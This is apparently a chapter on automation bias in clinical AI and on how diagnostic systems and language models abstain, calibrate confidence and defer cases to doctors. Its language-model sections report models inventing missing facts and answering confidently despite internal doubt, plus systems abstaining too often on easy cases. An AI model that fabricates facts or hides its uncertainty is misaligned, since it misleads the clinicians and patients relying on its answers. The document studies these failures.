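The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the fall from 80% to 20% compares their accuracy with right advice to their accuracy with wrong advice. The 60-point gap therefore includes both the gain from right suggestions and the loss from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20. The experiment is strong evidence that the suggestions influenced even experts, but it can't show how much less accurate anyone was with wrong advice than with none.

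The same gap appears in Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but only 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The advanced residents seem to have noticed the errors, since their median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when these were right and 1 when they were wrong. But the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and smaller errors might have misled more of these residents.

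In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group saw the model's own recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

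Doctors who were given model advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so. The trial shows that doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by its errors. It could not test whether the course helped, because no untrained doctors took part.

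Leroy, Lee and colleagues (*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 2026) asked 21 clinicians to read four children's case histories and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, a program highlighted possible signs of autism and suggested a decision. When the program was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The 0% is the most extreme figure in this section, but it also comes from the smallest numbers, since trainees made only four of these decisions and fully trained clinicians six.

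In one case, the researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism, while the program suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six clinicians who saw the program's suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the notes without the suggestion.

People may follow wrong advice from a colleague just as readily as from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. Doctors at a hospital that dropped its software and told them to ask each other would therefore still follow some wrong advice.

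### The break-even accuracy

A system can mislead its users and still help them on balance. Let p be the share of cases on which its advice is right. Let G be the gain in the user's accuracy on those cases and L the loss on the others, both compared with the same user's accuracy without advice. The average change in accuracy is

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both quantities. They showed photographs of moles to 623 people without medical training and asked whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that was right on 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the answer, similar images,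 or an explanation written by a language model.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

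For the written explanations, rounding the gain to 13 and the loss to 21 gives 21/34, or about 62%. The formula requires the gain and loss to have the same starting point, and both are measured from what the participants decided without the AI. Weighting them by the numbers of images confirms this, since (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12 is 7.65, which matches the overall improvement of 7.7 points.

The written explanations increased both the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones, but left the break-even accuracy about the same. They were the most helpful format with an AI that was right 83% of the time, but would be the most harmful with one that was right half the time, if the same gains and losses applied. They did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had the language model justify whatever answer the AI had given. In Zewe's *The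 benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that they gained overall only because the model was very good.

The break-even accuracy also depends on how good the users are. Suppose users are right with probability u on their own and, when they disagree with the advice, adopt it a fraction f of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In a yes-or-no task, G is then f(1 − u) and L is fu, so the break-even accuracy is u. Users who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore gain only from a system more accurate than they are, however often they follow it. The lay participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI, but their break-even accuracy was only 61% to 63%, which suggests that they had a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. The images that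 the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, so that they had fewer correct answers to lose by following it.

In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, correct alerts reduced the rate at which medical students missed dangerous drugs by 40.8 percentage points, and wrong alerts increased it by 28.7. The break-even accuracy is therefore 41%, which is low because the students missed so many dangerous drugs on their own. Counting a wrongly omitted safe drug as an equally serious error raises the break-even accuracy to 67%. The formula counts all errors alike, so it is only a rough guide when some are much worse than others. In the mole experiment, for example, most of the lay participants' improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which is worth less than finding the same number of melanomas.

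Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and the researchers concluded that expertise had made the doctors resilient. However, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

The researchers also found more "deferential" participants among 320 medical students who did the same task. They counted as deferential anyone who was right only on cases where the AI was right. But a doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of missing every case the AI got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. The measure therefore does not separate deference from lack of skill, which also weakens the finding that the most deferential users were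 the least accurate on their own.

### Why people check reliable systems less

Checking takes effort, and it pays off only when it catches an error. If a system is wrong in one case in five, a user who checks every answer soon finds a mistake. If it is wrong in one case in 200, the user may check for weeks and find nothing. A check is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × H > c,

where p is the system's accuracy as before, d the chance that the check catches an error, H the harm this prevents and c the cost of checking. Raising the accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts the value of each check to a tenth. A user who then checks less often may be acting sensibly.

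But users can cut back too far on checking. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its users catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. An improved version is wrong in only 40 cases, but its users check less and catch only 16, so 24 get through, more than before. This can happen only if users were catching most of the original system's errors. If they had caught only half, 50 would have got through, and the improved version would let through at most 40 even if nobody checked its advice.

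Lyell and colleagues cite Bailey and Scerbo (2007) as evidence that very accurate automation increases automation bias. Bailey and Scerbo studied people monitoring gauges and displays, so their findings may not fully apply to doctors, who have other reasons to look at a patient's notes. Dratsch and colleagues imitated a reliable system on a small scale by giving 10 correct suggestions, but every group received them, so nobody knows how much they contributed to the result.

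People also fail to catch wrong advice for reasons other than neglecting to check it. Lyell and colleagues describe experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it. In other tasks, a proper check takes almost as much work as doing the task alone. A doctor can glance at a spot that software has flagged during a colonoscopy, but checking a proposed diagnosis may mean reasoning through the whole case. Sánchez suggests that this difference is one reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

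### Experts who reject good advice

A user who ignored all advice would never over-rely on it but would also gain nothing from it. Experts' resistance to wrong advice may come partly from a general reluctance to take advice.

Leroy and colleagues found that their trained clinicians were right in only 56% of decisions when the autism program was right, compared with 68% without the program. They interpreted this as under-reliance, but their data do not support that well, because clinicians who ignored right advice would still have been right 68% of the time. Chance or harder cases could explain the lower figure, since it is only 9 decisions out of 16.

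Sánchez reports stronger evidence from a trial by Goh and colleagues. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and half of the physicians could also consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the physicians' answers. The trial did not establish why. The physicians may have asked the model poor questions as well as dismissed its good suggestions. The clinicians in the Nairobi trial also failed to follow much good advice, although there the model read the notes without needing a question.

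Under-reliance can easily cause more errors than over-reliance. If Goh and colleagues' scores were accuracies, and the model's errors were independent of the physicians', the model would be right and the physician wrong in about 24 cases in 100, and the reverse would be true in about 6. A physician who always followed the model would gain the 24 and lose the 6, but most experiments on automation bias measure only the losses.

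The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment also overrode some correct alerts. They often justified this by naming the condition the drug was meant to treat or noting that the patient already took it, but neither reason shows that the drug was safe.

### Error rates in experiments and in practice

Experimenters plant many errors because they would otherwise need far more participants. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions after the first 10 wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the treatment group's cases. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the program failed for half of the patients it gave alerts for. Most systems in clinical use are wrong less often.

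The average loss of accuracy from wrong advice is the error rate multiplied by the loss per error. With the 21-point loss from the mole experiment, an AI that is wrong on 17% of images lowers its users' accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, and one that is wrong on 3% lowers it by about 0.6. But the loss per error may depend on how often errors occur. Participants who see many errors in an hour may become suspicious, while doctors who see one a month may stop checking for them. Laboratory experiments therefore probably overstate the total harm from wrong advice, but they could understate how often doctors follow it when they receive it.

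The participants are often unrepresentative too. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices, usually members of the public or online workers. Participants who were doctors judged written cases or test images with no patient at risk, which might have made them less careful than usual.

Measurements from real practice are scarce because hospitals seldom record what a doctor would have decided without the advice. The best available evidence compares overall results with and without AI. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, at the same specificity of 98.5%. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but if so, they found more additional cancers with its help than they missed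 because of it.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. The endoscopists may have come to depend on the AI, but the patients may also have differed between the two three-month periods compared.

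Doctors can also keep using a poor system without realising how poor it is. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it. When Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Its users saw one patient at a time, and nobody had been counting the errors across patients.

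Legal claims may eventually supply some of the missing cases. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Such claims will reveal individual failures, but not errors that nobody noticed or cases where a doctor rejected wrong advice.

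## How a system decides that it does not know

Users follow some of the wrong advice they receive, so one way to protect them is to have the system give less wrong advice. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical software should be able to say "I don't know". Doctors routinely ask a colleague about an unusual case, but four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. When a system abstains, the doctor knows to look at the patient again or order another test.

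Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour made a similar case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026. In its summary of their article, CancerConnect proposes that hospitals record how often a system expresses uncertainty, compare this with its accuracy, and require more caution in serious decisions such as cancer treatment. Medical Economics (2026) quotes Celi's objection that doctors now use AI "as an oracle". Miller and Masarie made the same objection about diagnostic programs in 1990.

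A system that abstains withholds information. A doctor who would order a scan at a 20% chance of appendicitis can act on an estimate of 60%, but can do little with "I don't know". Kompa and colleagues suggest that the software could still display its estimate along with the warning. Abstention is easier to justify when the estimate itself is unreliable, so a developer needs to find out both how likely an answer is to be right and how reliable that estimate is.

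### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c. If the most probable answer has a probability of p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, because it is wrong that often. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when 1 − p is less than c, or

p > 1 − c.

If five abstentions are as bad as one error, the system should answer only when its likeliest answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. For example, when asked whether a patient has appendicitis, it should answer "yes" if the probability is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and abstain in between. If an abstention is at least half as bad as an error, the system should never abstain on a yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right.

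The system doesn't need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same answer when c is 0.2. A developer can therefore train one program to judge whether the probability is above 80% and another to judge whether it is above 20%. The system answers "yes" if both programs output yes, answers "no" if both output no, and abstains if only the second outputs yes.

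Choosing c is the hard part, because c has to account for the doctor's time, any delay to treatment and the errors that people make on the unanswered cases. Its value therefore depends on who handles those cases. If doctors get 15% of them wrong, c cannot be below 0.15.

Misses and false alarms also seldom cost the same. Let a miss cost M, a false alarm F, and let q be the probability that the patient is ill. Answering "no" costs qM on average and answering "yes" costs (1 − q)F. The system should therefore answer

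- "no" if q < c/M
- "yes" if q > 1 − c/F

and abstain in between. The urologist in the earlier example regarded a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so M is 9 and F is 1. If an abstention costs 0.2, the system should clear patients only when their risk is below about 2%, and flag them only when it is above 80%. As abstentions become more expensive, the two thresholds move towards each other. They meet at 10% when c reaches 0.9, and above that cost the system should always answer, using the urologist's original threshold.

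### Coverage and selective accuracy

A higher confidence threshold makes the system's answers more reliable but leaves more cases unanswered. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Suppose a calibrated system diagnoses 1,000 patients. Its confidence in its leading diagnosis is 95% for 400 of them, 85% for 300, 70% for 200 and 55% for 100.

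| System answers when its confidence is | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Total cost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any level | 100% | 83.0% | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Above 60% | 90% | 86.1% | 125 | 100 | 145 |
| Above 80% | 70% | 90.7% | 65 | 300 | 125 |
| Above 90% | 40% | 95.0% | 20 | 600 | 140 |

The total cost is lowest at a threshold of 80%, as Chow's rule predicts. Selective accuracy keeps rising above that threshold, so a developer who looked only at selective accuracy would make the system abstain too often.

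At the 80% threshold, the system withholds 105 wrong answers and 195 right ones. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, propose a measure of how well a system picks out its errors. They divide the ratio of wrong to right answers among those withheld by the same ratio among all the system's answers. The result here is 2.6, while a system that abstained at random would score about 1, however accurate it was.

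If nobody can agree on c, a hospital can set a target instead. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe how it can either fix the highest error rate it will accept and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize errors. To get 70% coverage, the developer ranks a set of cases by the system's confidence and puts the threshold just below the top 70%. These cases should not have been used in training, because models tend to be overconfident about cases they were trained on.

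### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A system can be unsure for two quite different reasons. The first, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, is that the findings fit more than one diagnosis. If a patient's symptoms are equally common in appendicitis and in harmless abdominal pain, more training on the same symptoms won't help the system tell the two apart, though a scan might.

An unfamiliar case is one that differs from the cases in the training data. It creates a form of epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would help reduce. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a program that locates organs on scans and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are mirrored.

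A system's reported probabilities mainly reflect the first kind of doubt. In an earlier example, Bayes' rule gave a disease a probability of 91% even though the patient's findings were rare in every disease on the list. A system using Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would still give that answer. A doctor should probably order another test in an ambiguous case but distrust everything the system reports about an unfamiliar one.

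### Thresholds on calibrated probabilities

The simplest method is to apply Chow's rule to the system's own probabilities. This requires the probabilities to be calibrated, but those from neural networks are often too high. To correct them, a developer needs at least a few hundred cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the network.

Suppose the network was about 90% confident in 200 of these cases but right in only 150. The histogram method replaces 90% with the observed 75% for all future cases in that band. Other methods fit a curve across all the bands. Isotonic regression allows a curve of any shape that never falls, while sigmoid scaling fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it needs fewer cases. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one adjustable number, T. For a yes-or-no question with T = 2, this replaces the odds with their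 square root, so 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3).

After any of these corrections, a system with a threshold of 80% would abstain on the 200 cases. Temperature scaling corrects where the threshold falls, but it keeps yes-or-no cases in the same order of confidence, so it does not improve the trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy. All these methods assume that future patients resemble those in the calibration set.

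### Disagreement among models

Another method is to train several models on the same task and measure how far their answers differ. If five models estimate a patient's risk at 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, their close match suggests that the case itself is ambiguous. If they estimate it at 10%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not contain enough information to determine the risk for such a patient.

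Kompa and colleagues used 1,000 models of heart disease, each trained on a different random sample of the same records, to estimate patients' risk. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. A doctor might want to examine the patient whose estimates varied more.

Training many large networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it uses one network, run many times with a different random set of its units switched off each time. According to Kompa and colleagues, both methods give good estimates of uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Neither method guarantees this, however. The models learned from the same records, so if those records contain no ruptured ovarian cysts, all of the models may confidently diagnose appendicitis in a patient who has one.

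### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also score how unusual a patient's measurements or scan are compared with the training data, before looking at any diagnosis. One version of this test estimates how common such measurements were in that data. Another trains a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary scans, and treats a scan as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical program that uses an outlier test of this kind to avoid making predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

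This test addresses the weakness of the early diagnostic programs, which had no measure of how unusual a case was. But it works only if unfamiliar cases look unusual in the data the system receives, so it would miss a patient with ordinary symptoms and a disease the system does not list. It also flags people whose data are unusual for harmless reasons, and a threshold set at the most unusual 1% of the training cases will flag about 1% of ordinary patients.

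### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with almost any model, even a poorly calibrated one.

The developer first runs the model on, say, 99 cases with known diagnoses. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If this is 0.85, the system lists for each new patient every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

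| Model's probabilities for a new patient | Set of answers |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis 92%, all others together 8% | Appendicitis |
| Appendicitis 70%, non-specific pain 20%, all others together 10% | Appendicitis, non-specific pain |
| Seven diagnoses, each about 14% | Empty |

The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, because the patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis.

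A set with one diagnosis is an ordinary answer. A set with several is a partial abstention that still gives the doctor diagnoses to consider, and an empty set means that no diagnosis was probable enough to include.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so the sets can be right less often for some groups. If four fifths of the patients are adults and the sets are right for 95% of them, the guarantee still holds when the sets are right for only 70% of the children. Kompa and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the rate for each kind of patient without further assumptions.

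The guarantee also does not apply separately to the one-diagnosis sets, which doctors are most likely to act on. Suppose 40% of patients get several diagnoses, and those sets include the correct one 99% of the time. The other 60% could get a single diagnosis that is right only 84% of the time, and the average would still be 90%. A hospital that wants 90% accuracy on single diagnoses has to measure that accuracy separately.

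### What is different about language models

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time and assigns a probability to each piece. It can express the same diagnosis as "appendicitis", "acute appendicitis" or "an inflamed appendix", and the probability of that diagnosis is split among these wordings. The probability of any one wording is therefore a poor measure of whether the diagnosis is correct.

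Users also ask language models questions that nobody could answer as written. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner whose dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it. Either response counts as an abstention in the benchmark.

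One way to measure a model's doubt is to ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Suppose seven of ten answers amount to appendicitis, two to an ovarian cyst and one to a kidney stone. A system with an 80% threshold would abstain, because only 70% of the answers agree. A method called semantic entropy summarises the whole spread as

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. This is 0 if all the answers agree, and 0.80 in the example (with natural logarithms). A second model usually does the grouping, by checking whether each answer implies the other. The method costs ten times as much computing as a single answer, and it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

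### Why training rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests of language models reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, this sets c at 1, so any answer that might be right is better than none. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Developers keep the training methods that raise test scores, and some of these methods produce guessing.

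Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4 points. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, make the same criticism of existing tests. Their test of factual knowledge subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

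Developers can also train models to abstain, for instance by finding questions that a model usually gets wrong and training it to respond "I don't know" to them. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how ordinary training affects abstention by testing one family of models after each stage. Training on example responses and then on people's preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but worsened it on questions that lacked essential context. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, though only one family of models was tested.

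A model may already contain some of the information it needs to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers often don't reflect this distinction.

### How often language models abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that the models should not have answered. Some were about things nobody knows, some rested on false premises and some left out necessary facts. The researchers made the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in standard mathematics and science problems.

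The models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one general set of questions, but on almost none in MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made the answers more accurate. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. An instruction that described when to abstain helped, and unnecessary abstentions increased only a little.

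A small language model graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human graders 88% of the time, so modest differences between models may not be real. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also old now.

Tests on medical questions found similar behaviour. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and added "I abstain". The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Offering an explicit option to abstain helped more than using a larger model or more elaborate instructions.

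The newest models do much better on factual questions. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows two later results, the first from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the second from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised test without the questions that had become too easy.

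| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised test | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |

The number of wrong answers halved, but the model did not abstain noticeably more often, so the improvement came mostly from answering more questions correctly. When Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining more than half the time.

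Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. A low rate alone does not show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%. The test consists of factual questions in fields from law to software, so it measures how models respond when they lack a fact rather than when a patient's symptoms are ambiguous.

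### Confident errors

A confidence threshold prevents only low-confidence errors. In the table of 1,000 patients, the system made 20 of its 170 errors at 95% confidence, and it could avoid those only by abstaining on every patient.

A calibrated system makes few confident errors, but many language models are badly calibrated on medical images. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test on 200 radiology cases in which several leading commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open models and models built for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong. The researchers calculated that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

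False information in the question can also produce confident errors. NEJM Clinician describes a study that inserted invented clinical details into 300 written cases, and reports that language models still confidently make things up instead of saying "I don't know". Asking a model several times may not help, because the question contains the same false detail each time.

### Moving to a new hospital

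Calibration can fail when a system moves to a hospital with a different base rate. If 20% of patients had appendicitis where the system was developed, but only 2% do at the new hospital, a patient given an 80% chance of appendicitis has an actual chance of about 25%. A system with an 80% threshold would still answer "appendicitis" for these patients, and would be wrong about three times in four.

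A hospital that knows its own base rate can correct for this with Bayes' rule. Differences in scanners or in how symptoms are recorded are harder to correct for, because they can change how strongly a finding points to a disease. Conformal prediction also generally loses its guarantee in a new hospital. Kompa and colleagues cite an extension that keeps the guarantee if the mix of patients has changed but the same findings still imply the same diagnoses. A hospital cannot verify that the findings still imply the same diagnoses without local outcomes.

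The safest course is to recalibrate the system on local patients before using it. This takes time, because hospitals have to know those patients' outcomes first. If the system answers 200 local cases and is right in 90% of them, the margin of error is still about 4 percentage points.

### Unequal abstention between groups

Average coverage and selective accuracy can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose a system sees 800 patients from a group common in its training data and 200 from a rare one. If it answers for 600 of the first group and 80 of the second, its coverage is 68% overall but only 40% for the rarer group. If patients must wait for a specialist when the system abstains, those in the rarer group will wait more often.

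The system can also abstain too little on the rarer group. If it answers 75% of cases in each group, and 94% of its answers are right for the common group but 80% for the rarer one, its overall selective accuracy is still 91%.

Raising the threshold may not fix this. Erik Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that abstaining more often raised average accuracy on five sets of images and texts, but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups and even lowered accuracy for some. For example, a program might learn to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. It may then be more confident in its wrong answers about untreated patients than in its right ones, so a higher threshold would remove the right ones first.

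A system can also abstain unequally on ill and healthy patients, which changes what an abstention implies about a patient's risk. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, compared two ways of limiting abstentions to about 30% of cases. On shellfish records, a method that limited only the overall rate abstained on 73% of the rarer class and 27% of the more common one. On hepatitis patients, it abstained on 12% of the rarer class and 31% of the more common one. The researchers' own method, which limits each class separately, abstained on 28% and 29% of the two shellfish classes.

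Separate limits for each group make the abstentions more even, but they do not improve diagnosis for the group that is harder to diagnose. If they lead the system to answer more of those cases, they may simply replace abstentions with errors. A program should not make predictions for young patients if it has no data on them, but these patients get no benefit from it until somebody collects the data.

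### Abstaining too often

A system can reach high selective accuracy by answering only the easy cases. In the table of 1,000 patients, the 90% threshold gives 95% accuracy on 400 patients. If a doctor would have found those 400 cases obvious, the answers change few decisions, and the doctor gets no help with the other 600. The system might still save time if it could handle the easy cases without a doctor.

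Developers should therefore report how often users alone would be wrong on the cases the system answers. If doctors alone are right in 94% of the 400 cases, following the system's answers would prevent at most about 4 errors. A lower threshold of 80% adds 300 answers that are right 85% of the time. If doctors alone are right in only 75% of these harder cases, following the system would prevent about 30 more errors, even though the lower threshold reduces its selective accuracy.

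A hospital can guard against both extremes by requiring a minimum coverage and a maximum error rate, and by checking why the system abstains. In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, Monnerat recommends testing whether a model detects missing data, conflicting evidence and questions outside its scope. If a model abstains just as often when the record is complete as when a vital test result is missing, the doctor can learn little from its abstentions about what to do next.

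## Dividing the cases between system and person

When a system abstains, a person has to decide the case, and abstaining helps only if that person is more likely to be right than the system. In deferral, a rule sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the system. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of online platforms, where an algorithm filters out obviously inappropriate posts and human moderators screen the rest.

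### When a division improves accuracy

Suppose a system is right on 75% of 1,000 cases. It is right on 92% of the 600 cases it answers, and its best guess would be right on 49.5% of the 400 it declines. A doctor working alone is right on 80% of the 1,000. If the system decides its 600 cases and the doctor decides the rest, then

accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × doctor's accuracy on the declined cases.

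The result depends on where the doctor makes mistakes.

| Doctor's accuracy on the 600 answered cases | Doctor's accuracy on the 400 declined cases | Doctor alone | Cases divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 65% | 80% | 81.2% |
| 95% | 57.5% | 80% | 78.2% |

If the doctor is equally good on both groups, the division adds 72 right answers to the doctor's 800. If the declined cases are hard for the doctor too, it adds only 12, because the system is then just 2 percentage points better than the doctor on the cases it answers. In the last row, the doctor is better than the system on the cases the system answers, so the division lowers accuracy, although it still leaves the doctor 600 fewer cases to judge. A hospital that knows only the doctor's overall accuracy cannot tell which row applies.

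Real doctors probably resemble the second row more than the first. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, compared AI models with 66 doctors on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. The doctors also made more mistakes on cases where a model was less certain, but they still outperformed it on its low-certainty cases. Referring those cases to doctors improved the joint result, but referring too many made it worse. The best share to refer ranged from about 5% to about 40%, depending on the method of measuring confidence.

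On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, dividing the cases between doctors and models raised the F1 score by about 4% over either alone. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Dividing the cases also took 75% less of the doctors' time. But more cases had to go to doctors when the data were unfamiliar, so a threshold chosen at one hospital may refer too few cases at another.

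### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost. Under deferral, the cost of passing on a case is mainly the chance that the person gets it wrong, which varies from case to case. In learning to defer, the developer estimates that chance from the person's past decisions. The system then defers when

P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(system's likeliest answer is right on this case).

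Mozannar and Sontag prove that this rule minimises errors, and that it turns into Chow's rule if deferring always costs the same.

The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose a system is 85% sure of its diagnosis for one patient and 60% sure for another. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2, the system answers for the first patient and declines the second. If the doctor has a 95% chance of being right about the first patient and 50% about the second, the system should do the reverse, which raises the expected number of correct diagnoses from 1.35 to 1.55 out of 2. If the doctor's time is costly, the system should defer only when the doctor's advantage exceeds that cost.

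One way to build such a system is to train it as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag object that the diagnostic model then ignores the person's strengths. A simple model cannot learn every kind of case well, so it should concentrate on the kinds the person gets wrong. Their method therefore trains both parts together by treating "defer" as an extra possible answer. For each training case, a network divides a total of 1 among the diagnoses and deferral, and training minimises

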